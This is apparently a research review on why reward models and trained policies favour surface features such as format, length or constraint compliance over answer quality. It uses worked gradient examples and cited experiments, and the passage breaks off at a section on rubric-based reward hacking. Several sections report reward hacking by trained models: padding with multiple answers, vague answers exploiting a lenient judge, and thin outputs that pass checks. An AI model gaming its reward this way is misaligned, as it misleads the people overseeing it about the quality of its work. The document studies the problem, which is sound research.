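A reward model can learn a single criterion much more easily than overall preference. *DMoERM* (Quan, 2024) showed this in an early experiment with a 1.8-billion-parameter Qwen model and mostly Chinese conversations. When Quan trained the model on people's overall preferences between role-play responses, accuracy on the training pairs rose quickly, but test accuracy levelled off at 56 per cent, compared with 50 for guessing. Six versions, each trained on one capability, such as empathy, conversational sense or richness of content, reached 80 to 86 per cent on test pairs labelled for that capability.

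An overall preference combines several qualities, and people weigh them differently. Two annotators may agree that one response is more empathetic and the other more detailed, yet disagree about which is better. On average, pairs of annotators agreed on 74 per cent of Quan's overall labels. In a smaller study of 200 pairs from text-creation tasks, annotators agreed more often about single capabilities than about overall preference. They also agreed more often about overall preference when they rated the capabilities first.

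The specialists were also trained on more consistent capability labels. Ernie Bot, Baidu's chatbot, judged each pair twice, with the responses in opposite orders, and Quan kept only the pairs that got the same verdict both times. This removed many close cases, which also made the specialists' test easier.

The 56 per cent and the 80 to 86 per cent were measured against different labels, so the difference between them doesn't show that learning a capability damaged the judgement of quality. Detecting damage would require testing the empathy specialist, for example, on overall preference before and after its training. Quan instead combined the six specialists and trained a small network on overall preferences to weigh their outputs. The narrow skills helped with the broad judgement, and accuracy on overall preference rose to 68 per cent. Some of that gain may come from preference data that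 Quan had held back for this step, but the finished system also beat other ways of combining reward models on the same dataset by 6 to 8 points.

Training with an easy cue can still damage an underlying skill. *Correct Labels Are Not Enough* (2026) trained question-answering models, not judges, on examples with a cue that pointed to an answer. Models whose training cue was always right later followed it almost every time, even when it was misleading. With the cue removed, their accuracy stayed high on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. On the school mathematics problems of GSM8K, it was only 32 to 41 per cent, compared with 81 to 87 per cent for models whose training cue had been right half the time. Whether a shortcut overrides a skill or leaves the model without it may therefore depend on the task. For reward models, normal accuracy on RM-Bench gives a partial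 check, because a model that could no longer judge correctness would do badly there too.

### Judges that overlook explicit criteria

*IF-RewardBench* (Wen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that reward models are not good at spotting which response satisfies an instruction's constraints. They should be good at this if preference training made judges attend too closely to constraints. The benchmark contains 842 instructions with an average of about five constraints each. For each instruction, a single language model wrote eight responses, which limited differences in writing style. Human annotators or existing scripts then recorded which constraints each response met.

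The benchmark ranks one response above another only if the first meets every constraint that the second meets and at least one more. If response A meets only a length limit and response B meets only a keyword requirement, the benchmark does not rank them. The remaining preferences form a graph for each instruction, with about seven responses and eleven preferences. Annotators removed pairs that differed greatly in style or writing quality, so a judge's score depends mainly on how well it recognises which constraints each response meets.

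Wen and colleagues scored each judge's ranking by its Kendall correlation with the graph, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is no relation and −1 is a complete reversal. Human annotators who had not helped build the dataset scored 0.755 when given a checklist of the constraints. Gemini 3 Pro was the best of the tested language models at 0.609, followed by Gemini 3 Flash at 0.572 and GPT-5.1 at 0.525. The models had the most trouble noticing violations. They did better on numerical and format constraints than on constraints about style or social situation, which fits the idea that explicit features are easier to judge. The comparison covered 22 judges but none of the three newer models that Yoon and colleagues used to rate frontier systems.

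Without the checklist, Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.513, while the best dedicated reward model scored 0.133. These reward models can hardly have become too strict about constraints, since they barely detect when a response breaks one. Training a policy against them would do little to encourage outputs like "No. 0 1 2 3 4". If the policy learned a surface fault from them, it would more likely be excessive length or formatting.

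Pitis and colleagues found that some preference models disregarded even a forceful instruction. They added a criterion that asked for bad examples and told the judge to rate poor responses higher. A judge that followed it would have disagreed with most of the original human choices. UltraRM, a 13-billion-parameter reward model, still agreed with 71.9 per cent of them on Chatbot Arena, down from 77.1 per cent without the criterion. Yet ordinary criteria raised the same model's accuracy on the reversible pairs from 52.3 to 87.6 per cent. It seems to follow a criterion more readily when choosing between two reasonable answers than when the criterion contradicts its usual preference for good ones. Training on reversible pairs reduced the problem for the Mistral model, whose agreement under the "bad examples" criterion fell from 64.8 to 51.8 per cent.

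Requests for a particular style cause similar problems. Zhou and Li (2026), in *RMGAP*, generated four responses to each of 1,097 prompts, varying features such as formality, conciseness and technical detail. They then had language models write a new prompt for each response, so that only that response of the four was suitable. For a question about armed robbery, one new prompt asks for a precise legal definition, while another asks for an explanation for teenagers at a community safety workshop. A judge that always favours one style would choose the same response for each new prompt.

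The reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B did best on single comparisons, choosing correctly in 69.97 per cent of them. Picking the right response out of four was harder. Qwen3-235B, a large general model that ranked all four responses at once, did best with 49.27 per cent, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. Reward models therefore adapt to a requested style to some extent, but often prefer a response in the wrong style. Many judgements also changed with the wording of the request. Across three paraphrases of the same prompt, Skywork's full ranking stayed the same in about 58 per cent of cases and Qwen3-235B's in only 16 per cent.

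Zhou and Li also tested the DPO version of Tülu 3 8B, which Pyatkin and colleagues later trained with IF-RLVR. A DPO policy can serve as a judge because its probabilities imply a score for each response. The DPO version scored the response in the requested style higher in 55.4 per cent of comparisons, close to chance, compared with 62.7 per cent for the separate Tülu 3 reward model.

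## Why does training favour the explicit feature over quality?

Training favours the explicit feature because the loss or reward depends only on whether a score agrees with a label, or whether a response passes a check. If the explicit feature predicts the labels more often than quality does, gradient descent gives it more weight, even in a model that began by judging quality well. In IF-RLVR, the reward leaves out quality, so training makes thin answers that pass the check more likely and full answers that fail it less likely. The examples below show both effects with simple arithmetic, although real models are far more complicated.

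### The gradient of a preference pair

Suppose that a reward model looks at only two properties of a response, a surface feature and its quality. For each preference pair, let s be +1 if the chosen response does better on the surface feature, −1 if it does worse and 0 if the two tie. Let q be the same for quality. The chosen response's lead in score is

r = a·s + b·q,

where a and b are the weights that training adjusts. The Bradley-Terry loss for the pair is L = −log σ(r). The slope of log σ(r) is 1 − σ(r), so

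∂L/∂a = −(1 − σ(r))·s and ∂L/∂b = −(1 − σ(r))·q.

With a step size of 1 and all pairs in one batch, each step of gradient descent increases a by the average of (1 − σ(r))·s and b by the average of (1 − σ(r))·q.

The factor 1 − σ(r) is the probability the model assigns to the rejected response being the preferred one. A pair therefore changes the model little if the model already ranks it correctly with confidence, and a lot if the model ranks it badly wrong. The formula treats s and q the same way, so any preference for the surface feature has to come from the data.

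### A two-feature example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. In 80 of 100 preference pairs, the label follows the surface feature, as when a program picks whichever response kept to a word limit. Quality is unrelated to the label in these pairs, so the chosen response is better in 40 and worse in 40. In the remaining 20 pairs, the responses tie on the surface feature and the label follows quality. The model starts with a weight of a = 0.2 on the surface feature and b = 1.0 on quality.

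| Pairs | s | q | r | 1 − σ(r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40, chosen response better on both | +1 | +1 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 40, chosen response better only on the surface | +1 | −1 | −0.8 | 0.69 |
| 20, tied on the surface | 0 | +1 | 1.0 | 0.27 |

The first step changes a by 0.4 × 0.23 + 0.4 × 0.69 = +0.37. It changes b by 0.4 × 0.23 − 0.4 × 0.69 + 0.2 × 0.27 = −0.13. The largest term in both changes comes from the 40 pairs in which the model preferred the better answer but the worse one was labelled as preferred.

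| Steps | a | b | Probability given to the better answer in a conflict pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 69% |
| 1 | 0.57 | 0.87 | 57% |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.78 | 48% |
| 7 | 1.82 | 0.64 | 24% |

In a conflict pair, the better answer's score exceeds the other's by b − a. From the second step, a is larger than b, so the model judges every conflict pair by the surface feature. After about seven steps b starts to recover, but it always stays below a.

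Agreement with the training labels rises from 60 to 100 per cent, so the run looks like a success, but accuracy on conflict pairs falls from 100 per cent to zero. When two answers tie on the surface feature, the model still picks the better one every time, because b stays above zero. The Skywork reward model showed a milder version of this pattern on RM-Bench.

### Changing the mix of pairs

With the proportions reversed, 20 labels follow the surface and 80 pairs tie on it. The quality weight b grows faster at first, and after one step a = 0.29 and b = 1.17. But the surface weight a still overtakes b after about 30 steps, when both are near 2.4. Neither mix contains a pair whose label goes against the surface, so a model with a > b > 0 gets every pair right. The few pairs whose chosen response is the worse answer keep raising a relative to b until the model reaches that state. Reweighting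 only delays the point where a overtakes b here, though the delay may be enough for a developer who makes a single pass through the data.

Adding conflict pairs labelled by quality can stop a from overtaking b. Suppose 60 of them join the original 100 pairs, where they counteract the 40 whose labels favour the worse answer. The lead of b over a shrinks from 0.8 towards log(60/40), or about 0.41, and stops there. At that point the model gives the better answer a 60 per cent chance, which matches the share of conflict pairs labelled by quality. With fewer than 40 added pairs, a would still overtake b eventually. Pairs of equally good answers that the model has to score alike would also limit a.

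### When every label is correct

Even when every label is right, a surface feature can slow the learning of quality, because once the model uses it to predict the labels, little error remains to train on. Suppose the chosen response is better on both surface and quality in every pair. Both weights then receive the same push, 1 − σ(a + b), where a is the weight on the surface feature and b is the weight on quality. If the model already relies on the surface feature, with a = 2 and b = 0.2, the push is 0.10. Without that feature it would be 0.45, so the model would learn quality more than four times as fast.

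*Gradient Starvation* (2020) analyses this effect for cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, which has the same form as the Bradley-Terry loss. Its theorem covers two coupled features of unequal strength in a network so wide that its output is nearly linear in its parameters. In this setting, strengthening the stronger feature reduces the trained network's response to the weaker one.

The paper's simplest experiment trained a small network to separate two classes of points on a plane. When the points were shifted slightly so that a straight line could separate the classes, the network used only the horizontal axis. Longer training, dropout and a different optimiser did not change this. According to the paper, ignoring weak features can be useful if the dominant feature remains as reliable in later use as it was in training. For a reward model, this condition does not hold on conflict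 pairs.

The frequency of a feature matters as well as its strength. *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) found that features which occur in most examples slow the learning of rarer ones. In its example, a classifier of cats and dogs learned the brightness of the pictures but not the whiskers or outlines, though the pictures also contained these.

*Understanding the Learning Dynamics of Alignment with Human Feedback* (Im and Li, 2024) provides direct evidence from preference training. Im and Li used DPO to teach the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 to say whether it would make certain statements, such as ones that express an agreeable character. Each trait had 500 statements that fitted it and 500 that did not. DPO reduced the loss faster on traits for which the model's internal representations of the two sets were already far apart. When Im and Li trained two traits together,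 the model learned the one with the higher "priority level" faster. This level depends on how far apart a trait's two sets are and how well the trait's direction matches the average direction over all traits.

Im and Li also proved that the first DPO update is proportional to that average difference between preferred and dispreferred examples. Likewise, in the two-feature example, if both weights began at zero, the first step would be 0.4 for a and 0.1 for b, in proportion to the average values of s and q. A model may well distinguish responses more easily by whether they meet a word limit than by how well they reason, which would give the word limit the same advantage. But they compared character traits with each other, not constraints with quality, and a model that learns a trait slowly has not necessarily become worse at it.

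### Eight responses and one check

A policy trained with GRPO faces a harsher version of the problem. How far GRPO raises or lowers a response's probability depends on its advantage within the group:

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose that in a group of eight responses, the group size Yoon and colleagues used, two are almost empty but pass the check, while six are full answers that fail it. Passing earns a reward of 1 and failing earns 0, so the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each almost empty response gets an advantage of +1.73, and each full answer gets −0.58. Training therefore makes all six full answers less likely, including any that missed the constraint by one word.

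If one of the full answers also passes, it gets +1.29, the same as each empty response. The other five get −0.77, so full answers still lose probability on average. If all eight responses pass, every advantage is zero, and the check cannot favour a good answer over an empty one. Only the penalty for moving away from the starting model then protects quality, and Yoon and colleagues set its coefficient at just 0.001. In terms of Bayes' rule, they describe the reward as omitting how likely a response is given the request alone. Adding a quality score to the reward could fill this gap, provided the check does not outweigh it.

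For their DPO experiment, Pyatkin and colleagues collected responses from five models to prompts with up to five constraints. The share that met every constraint ranged from 6 per cent for Llama 3 8B to 26 per cent for Qwen 72B, so a group with six failures out of eight is not unusually bad. Training also reinforces a pass more strongly when passes are rare. If only one response in eight passes, its advantage is +2.65. This may help explain why quality fell most on word constraints, which were hardest for the starting models.

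The responses that pass are probably thin because following even a simple surface instruction can make a model leave out content. In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models simple bans, such as no commas or no use of the word "the". In side-by-side comparisons by a judge model, the responses lost between 17 and 48 per cent of their comprehensiveness. Ten human evaluators, who compared responses from three of the models without knowing which had the ban, found losses of a similar size. Only about half of the factual claims extracted from a sample of the unrestricted responses also appeared in the restricted ones.

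The models could have written most of the missing text. Llama 3.1 8B kept 49 per cent of its usual length when it had to answer and obey the ban at once, but 96 per cent when it first answered freely and then rewrote the answer to fit the ban. The figures were 52 and 91 per cent for Mistral 7B, and 13 and 59 per cent for Qwen 2.5 7B. A full answer that obeys the constraint is therefore often possible, but the model rarely writes one on its first attempt. GRPO can reinforce only the responses it samples, and for such a policy most of those are thin.

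The three base models tested, which had no instruction tuning, showed only small and inconsistent effects. The weakness therefore seems to arise after pretraining. The comparison does not separate the effects of supervised fine-tuning from those of preference training, and it does not include IF-RLVR.

### What models learned from stripped instructions

An earlier experiment with supervised fine-tuning showed how much a model can gain by learning the form of an answer. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) fine-tuned T5, a 770-million-parameter language model, on a large collection of language tasks, each with a written definition and examples. In a stripped version, they reduced the definition of a classification task to its list of possible labels. For most other tasks, they removed the definition entirely.

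Models trained and tested with the stripped definitions scored almost as well as models given the full ones. In another version, Kung and Peng kept the definitions but trained models on examples with wrong answers in the right format. The wrong answers made almost no difference with 50 or fewer training items per task, but correct examples worked slightly better with 200 or more.

They then compared the tuned model with a program that guessed at random among the permitted labels and got 42.6 per cent of classification items right. After training on one item per task, T5 got 43 per cent, up from about 13 per cent before tuning. The share of its answers that were valid labels rose from 27 to 97 per cent, so most of the early gain could come from learning which answers were allowed. With 200 items per task, T5 reached 52 per cent, which shows that it did eventually learn more than the format.

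The prompts in the definition experiment still included two correct examples of the task, so the models had information about it beyond the stripped definition. The definition also mattered more in some settings. When Kung and Peng stripped the definitions at test time, Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model tuned on varied instructions, lost 3.4 points on classification but 9.6 on tasks that required it to write text. They did not study preference training, and they noted that a model may understand instructions to some degree before any tuning.

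In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 on 1,030 good responses with the instructions removed. The model still learned to follow instructions. It won 43.3 per cent of comparisons with a normally tuned version, while the untuned model won 2.4 per cent. The untuned model could already match instructions to answers. It gave an instruction's real response a higher probability than a response to another instruction in 80.4 per cent of cases, compared with 77.4 per cent after normal tuning.

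On this reading, Kung and Peng's models did not need to learn what instructions mean, because pretraining had already taught them much of it. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites their work in support of the superficial alignment hypothesis, the view that fine-tuning mainly steers style and draws out existing abilities. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) criticises the hypothesis for using vague terms such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". Critics also point out that many tasks need much further training before performance levels off.

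Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, more cleanly isolated how models learn form. They taught small language models the capitals of fictional countries. One model first saw some capitals in five kinds of wording, such as questions and commands, while another saw them only in plain statements. Both then learned new capitals from plain statements. When prompted for the new capitals with a list entry such as "- Capital of X:", the model with varied experience gave 97.7 per cent of them and the other gave none. A model whose earlier examples all had the wrong capitals still gave 63.9 per cent. Models can therefore learn form from false content, although the models with correct examples also had more varied wording to learn from.

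These experiments explain why models learn form easily, but not why quality would fall. Learning a format from a few examples does not in itself make a model's answers worse. Quality falls only when the training signal rewards form where it conflicts with substance, as in the 40 preference pairs with the worse answer marked as chosen or the group of eight with two empty passes.

### Where the simple account falls short

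The two-feature model has separate weights for surface and quality, whereas a real network uses many of the same parameters for both. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues found signs of this overlap. A linear predictor could estimate the length of a response from the model's internal state before the model began writing, explaining between 51 and 94 per cent of the variation. The same method failed on base models. Shared parameters could make the damage worse, for example if brevity learned on prompts with hard constraints carried over to easy ones. That would fit the drop in quality on prompts that Yoon and colleagues' models had already passed. But sharing can also help, as when Quan's narrow judges improved a model of overall preference.

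A real language model can also make a feature's weight depend on the prompt, so it can learn to value brevity only when the prompt requests it. In the example, the weight a is the same for every prompt, so learning to value brevity means valuing it even when nobody asked for it. Prompt-dependent weights may explain why Pitis and colleagues' reward model learned to apply stated criteria with no clear loss on general tests.

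Real runs often start from models that judge quality well, which the starting value of b = 1.0 represents only crudely. Starting at b = 3.0 delays the crossing from the second step to the fifth. The example therefore predicts that good initial judgement offers little lasting protection when the labels ignore quality. It cannot predict how long the crossing would take in a real run, because a step in the example does not correspond to a fixed amount of real training.

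The example also makes the surface feature too easy to learn, because the feature is available from the start as a single number. A real policy has to learn to write sentences that obey an unfamiliar rule, which may be why program-labelled DPO pairs barely changed Tülu 3's constraint scores in the experiment by Pyatkin and colleagues.

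## What do accuracy curves over training steps reveal?

Accuracy curves can show whether a model loses semantic judgement while it learns a surface feature, and when the loss begins, but only if the feature and the judgement have separate curves. In the clearest case, a small model rewarded only for format lost most of its accuracy within 20 training steps. In other runs, the model learned the surface feature quickly but improved slowly or hardly at all in substance. Before-and-after comparisons, such as those by Yoon and colleagues, can't show whether quality fell at once, fell late or rose before it fell.

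### Why one curve is not enough

An accuracy trajectory is a model's accuracy on one fixed test set, measured at successive checkpoints (saved copies of the model). A single curve usually averages over the whole test set. For a reward model tested on preference pairs, leaving ties aside, that average is

overall accuracy = w · A + (1 − w) · C.

Here C is accuracy on conflict pairs, A is accuracy on pairs where the better answer also does better on the surface feature, and w is the share of pairs without a conflict.

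Suppose that 80 of 100 test pairs have no conflict. During training, accuracy on these pairs (A) rises from 75 to 95 per cent, while accuracy on the 20 pairs with a conflict (C) falls from 70 to 30 per cent. Overall accuracy still rises from 74 to 82 per cent, because a one-point gain in A offsets a four-point loss in C here. A developer who sees only the average would see no reason to stop training. Miao and colleagues' Phi reward model had the same problem on RM-Bench.

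Plotting two curves avoids this. For a policy, they are constraint satisfaction and response quality, and for a reward model, they are accuracy on the trained feature and accuracy on conflict pairs. Both curves need the same checkpoints, starting with the model before training, and the prompts, sampling settings and scoring rules must stay fixed across checkpoints. The early checkpoints should be close together because format can change within a few dozen steps.

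### What each shape supports

| Surface feature | Semantic judgement | Likely reading | Other explanations to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| rises | rises | no trade-off so far | the semantic test contains few conflict pairs |
| rises | stalls | the model is learning form, not substance | the test is too small, or training was too short |
| rises | falls | a trade-off | the scorer can't read the new format |
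| rises | peaks early, then falls | over-optimisation after the peak | the judge model favours a style that training removes |
| falls | falls | ordinary overfitting or a failed run | the test data differ from the training data |

Gao, Schulman and Hilton found the same shape, with an early peak. In all these cases, the curves show only what happened during the run. Attributing a fall to the reward also requires a matched run with a different reward, as in Yoon and colleagues' control.

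The direction of the semantic curve matters more than whether the other curve crosses it. In the two-feature example, the crossing mattered because both weights contributed to the same score, but accuracy curves often have different scales. Guessing gets half of all preference pairs right but almost no mathematics problems, so one curve may start far above the other.

### A reward for format alone

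A small open experiment described on LessWrong in 2026 shows an extreme case of the trade-off, though it used reinforcement learning against programmatic checks rather than preference training. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a half-billion-parameter model, on school mathematics problems from GSM8K. The model was prompted to reason step by step and put its final answer inside a pair of tags.

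The experimenter trained three copies with GRPO on 100 problems, rewarding one only for using the tags, another only for a correct answer, and the third for both, with a weight of 0.7 on correctness and 0.3 on format. Every 20 steps, a program measured format compliance and accuracy on test problems. It counted an answer as correct if the last number in the response was right, with or without tags.

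| Step | Format reward: format | Format reward: accuracy | Answer reward: format | Answer reward: accuracy | Combined: format | Combined: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.438 | 0.228 | 0.390 | 0.258 | 0.390 | 0.258 |
| 20 | 0.968 | 0.060 | 0.155 | 0.335 | 0.645 | 0.223 |
| 60 | 1.000 | 0.040 | 0.085 | 0.318 | 0.792 | 0.275 |
| 100 | 1.000 | 0.025 | 0.062 | 0.335 | 0.838 | 0.325 |

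With the format reward, the model lost almost three-quarters of its accuracy in the first 20 steps and nearly all of it by step 100. A single curve averaging format and accuracy would have risen from 0.333 to 0.513 over the run. The separate format and accuracy curves never cross in this run because format compliance was higher from the start, but they cross under the answer reward, where accuracy improved and the model stopped using the tags.

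The combined reward improved both. Accuracy dipped slightly at step 20 before recovering, so a developer who stopped training there might have seen a trade-off that later training removed. The test had only 50 problems, so a dip this small could be chance.

Like IF-RLVR, the format reward does not check whether the response answers the question. Scoring errors are unlikely to explain such a large fall in accuracy. When a judge model read 500 responses to check the last-number rule, 96 per cent of the answers the rule counted as correct were correct, and the rule found 91 per cent of all correct answers. But those responses seem to have come from the untrained model, so the check may not hold fully for the format-trained one. The experiment also used only one training run per reward, on a very small model, so it shows that a format reward can destroy accuracy quickly but not how often this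 happens.

### Strict and lenient scores

A single accuracy score can mix form and substance. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, separated the two for models trained on mathematics. Their main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and they saved a checkpoint every 50 steps up to step 600. Here too, a program checked the answers during reinforcement learning, giving a reward of 1 if the answer was correct and inside a required wrapper, such as a pair of tags, and 0 otherwise.

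Strict accuracy uses the same rule as the reward. Lenient accuracy ignores the wrapper and counts a correct answer wherever it appears. The tag rate is the share of responses with a valid wrapper, correct or not. In the study, strict accuracy was within 0.025 of the product of lenient accuracy and the tag rate. A model can therefore double its strict accuracy by using the wrapper twice as often, without solving any more problems.

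Most of the improvement was in formatting. Training on GSM8K raised strict accuracy on MATH-500, a harder test, by 0.13, but lenient accuracy by only 0.03. On GSM8K, the gains were 0.23 and 0.05. In one problem about DVDs, the original model got the correct answer, 7, but failed the strict test because it left out the required wrapper around the answer. The trained model did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

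In these runs, the surface curve rose steeply while the semantic curve rose slightly or stayed flat. Lenient accuracy on MATH-500 changed by between −0.02 and +0.04 across five training runs, so there is little sign of damage. The reward in these runs required a correct answer, unlike the format-only reward.

Du and colleagues also examined how the model changed internally, using a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rebuilds a model's activity from a dictionary of features. Only a few features are active at a time (32 of 12,288 here), so researchers can often interpret a feature from the text that activates it. To follow the same feature throughout training, they trained one autoencoder on activity from all the checkpoints. Separate autoencoders for each checkpoint would have numbered their features differently.

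The features that grew the most were those that responded to arithmetic operators, the marks around formulas, paragraph breaks and the start of a new reasoning step. Those that shrank responded to the objects and units in a problem and to connecting text. About 86 per cent of the total growth came before step 50. Lenient accuracy did not fall, so a weaker feature for units doesn't mean the model had forgotten how to handle them.

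To test whether the growing features caused the improvement, the researchers added them artificially to the original model's activity.

| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Tag rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.050 | 0.275 | 0.092 |
| Original with added features | 0.192 | 0.333 | 0.600 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.175 | 0.308 | 0.533 |

The added features reproduced the gain in strict accuracy, and most of the change came from the wrapper. The differences in lenient accuracy were small compared with their margins of error. Other features mattered for the mathematics itself. Removing a set of arithmetic-linked features from the trained model cut its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 0.358 to 0.242, while removing a comparison set of format features changed it by at most 0.008.

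A flat semantic curve can also mean that training stopped too soon. The early plateau in this study came from a learning rate that shrank towards the end of the run. When the researchers restarted from the plateau and trained for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, lenient accuracy reached 0.408, compared with 0.300 for the original model. The tag rate reached 0.983, so almost every correct answer also passed the strict test.

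### Reward models that start with length

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023), an early study of reward models, provides evidence from preference training itself, with length as the surface feature. It followed individual preference pairs through several passes over the training data and averaged each pair's margin, r(chosen) − r(rejected), over every pass except the first. A large positive margin means that the model scored the chosen response much higher than the rejected one, in line with the label, and a large negative margin means the reverse.

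Most pairs had an average margin near zero, so the models learned little from them. When a model made a confident prediction, it usually favoured the longer response, whether or not the label agreed. Yet always picking the longer response would have matched the label in only 56 to 63 per cent of pairs, depending on the dataset. Because each margin is an average over several passes, the result can't show whether the models learned length before anything else.

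Singhal and colleagues then trained policies against these reward models with PPO, another reinforcement learning algorithm. To measure how much of the rise in reward came from longer responses, they grouped responses by length, in steps of 20 tokens, and compared rewards within each group. Any gain within a group must come from something other than a shift to longer responses.

| Preference data | Total rise in reward | Rise at similar length |
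|---|---|---|
| WebGPT (questions answered from web sources) | 0.82 | 0.02 |
| Stack (technical questions) | 0.89 | 0.48 |
| RLCD (conversation) | 0.94 | 0.25 |

On WebGPT, almost all of the increase in reward came from longer answers. Judge models preferred the PPO policy's answers to the starting model's in 58 per cent of comparisons, but a policy rewarded only for approaching a target length won 56 per cent. The judges' preference is therefore weak evidence of better content.

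A larger study found that reward models can stop relying on this shortcut as they train. In *WorldPM*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters on about 15 million pairs of answers from StackExchange, a group of question-and-answer sites. They counted the answer with more net votes as the better one and showed the models each pair only once. They plotted separate accuracy curves for pairs in which the chosen answer was longer and pairs in which it was shorter.

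Accuracy on pairs with a longer chosen answer reached 82 per cent very early and stayed there. Accuracy on pairs with a shorter chosen answer began at 57 per cent and rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so each doubling of the data brought a similar gain. If votes reflect quality, these pairs are conflict pairs for length. Accuracy on them improved without falling on the other pairs, which is evidence against a trade-off in this setting.

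At first, the models' choices also correlated more closely with length than the voters' choices did. This correlation tended to fall as the training data and the models grew, probably because StackExchange provided many pairs in which the shorter answer won. The original pairs in the two-feature example included no such pairs.

The two studies are compatible. Singhal and colleagues also took their Stack data from StackExchange votes, but they used only 100,000 pairs, so their reward models may have been at the stage where length still dominates. However, the models and training methods also differed.

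One result from Wang and colleagues looks more like a trade-off between constraints and substance, but the difficulty of the questions explains it better. During training, the 7-billion-parameter model's loss fell slightly on pairs that tested IFEval constraints but rose on harder coding and science questions. The 72-billion-parameter model improved on all of these, and the smaller model also improved on an easier coding test. The rise in loss doesn't necessarily mean that accuracy fell, because loss can also rise when a model becomes overconfident.

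### How ordinary overfitting differs

In *LatentCP-DPO*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) produced a clear case of ordinary overfitting during preference training. They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct with DPO on HelpSteer2, a human preference dataset, after randomly reversing 20 per cent of the training labels. They kept the test labels correct and averaged the results over eight runs.

| Plain DPO | Epoch 4 | Epoch 8 |
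|---|---|---|
| Loss on training labels | 0.328 | 0.114 |
| Loss on test labels | 0.682 | 0.734 |
| Test accuracy | 57.07% | 54.13% |

Between epochs 4 and 8 (an epoch is one pass through the training data), plain DPO's loss on the test pairs rose from slightly below 0.693 to clearly above it, while its fit to the training labels kept improving. A model that gave each response a 50 per cent chance would have a loss of 0.693. Random label errors follow no surface feature, so the model could fit them only by memorising individual pairs. The researchers' own method, which trains more cautiously where preferences are uncertain, kept test accuracy near 57.4 per cent.

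A surface shortcut would have lowered accuracy only on conflict pairs and left it high on ordinary held-out pairs from the training source. A third curve, for these held-out pairs, therefore helps separate the two faults. Liu and colleagues did not measure length or format, so their curves can't show whether plain DPO also relied on a surface feature.

### Misleading curves

A scorer that accepts only one exact format can make a working model appear to fail. *Calibrated Enough to Know, Not Calibrated to Act* (Aggarwal, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that learned to decline questions nobody could answer in advance, such as whether a price would rise. The model went through supervised fine-tuning and then DPO. A strict parser, which accepted decisions only after one label, failed to read 13.2 per cent of the DPO model's responses, compared with 2.8 per cent before DPO. A more flexible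 parser failed on 0.5 and 0.2 per cent respectively. The DPO model had mostly switched to an equivalent label.

A flexible parser doesn't remove every formatting problem. On another test in the same study, the DPO model gave an answer that a parser could read to only 79.2 per cent of 48 answerable questions about the future, down from 95.8 per cent before DPO. Aggarwal attributes the missing answers to formatting, since the model did not decline any of these questions. The responses need checking to tell whether a fall in parsed answers reflects worse performance or only a change in formatting.

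The way a model generates its answers can reverse the result. In a later run of the small GSM8K experiment, the reward depended on whether the last number was correct. Accuracy rose from 0.265 to 0.325 when the model sampled its answers, but fell from 0.460 to 0.320 (seven answers out of 50) when it always chose the most probable next token. The two tests also used different scorers, a program for the sampled answers and a judge model for the others.

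Curves measured on training prompts can also mislead. In one of Du and colleagues' longer runs, the average response to the training prompts shrank from 205 tokens to 9, little more than a tagged answer, while the reward stayed high. The same checkpoints still wrote solutions of normal length for new problems from GSM8K and MATH-500, so the apparent collapse was limited to the training prompts.

An early peak in measured quality may come from the judge's preference about length. Wang and colleagues used checkpoints of their largest reward model to choose the best of 256 responses from another model. On Alpaca Eval, the chosen responses scored best after 0.6 million training pairs, but on Arena Hard they kept improving until 10 million. The reward model chose shorter responses as it trained. Alpaca Eval's uncorrected scores rise strongly with length, while Arena Hard's judge is instructed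 to value concise answers. Because length affects both tests, the early peak alone doesn't show that the reward model's judgement got worse.

Training reward is a particularly poor substitute for a quality curve. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical questions. In one run, the model earned the reward for correctness if the reference answer appeared anywhere in its final answer. It learned to list several answers, which increased its reward. But a judge model accepted only 25.2 per cent of its answers on the evaluation questions, compared with 43.2 per cent for the starting model. The judge was told to penalise multiple answers, so the fall doesn't mean that the model lost medical knowledge. Its accuracy on multiple-choice questions was higher than before training.

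The same study also rewarded ranked lists of answers, using a judge model to decide which answers were correct. The evaluation score gave full credit for a correct answer in first place, half for second, a third for third, and so on. When Taveekitworachai and colleagues simplified the judge's instructions during training, the model earned more reward by giving vague or grouped answers. Its training reward was higher than that of the model trained with the full instructions, but its evaluation score was lower, at 26.2 per cent compared with 48.7 per cent.

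## Do rubrics and checklists solve the problem?

Rubrics solve part of the problem. They can reward an answer's content as well as its form, so an empty response that obeys a word limit no longer earns full marks. But models trained with rubrics tend to neglect whatever the rubric omits or barely rewards. In the most detailed study, a policy learned to write long answers that covered more of the rubric's points but were less accurate and less concise. Policies also exploit judges that are too lenient. Nearly all of this evidence comes from reinforcement learning on models that could already follow instructions, not from preference training.

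### How a rubric becomes a reward

A person or a language model first writes a list of criteria for each prompt and gives each criterion a weight. The policy then writes a response, a judge model decides which criteria it meets, and the weighted marks are added up. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, define the reward as

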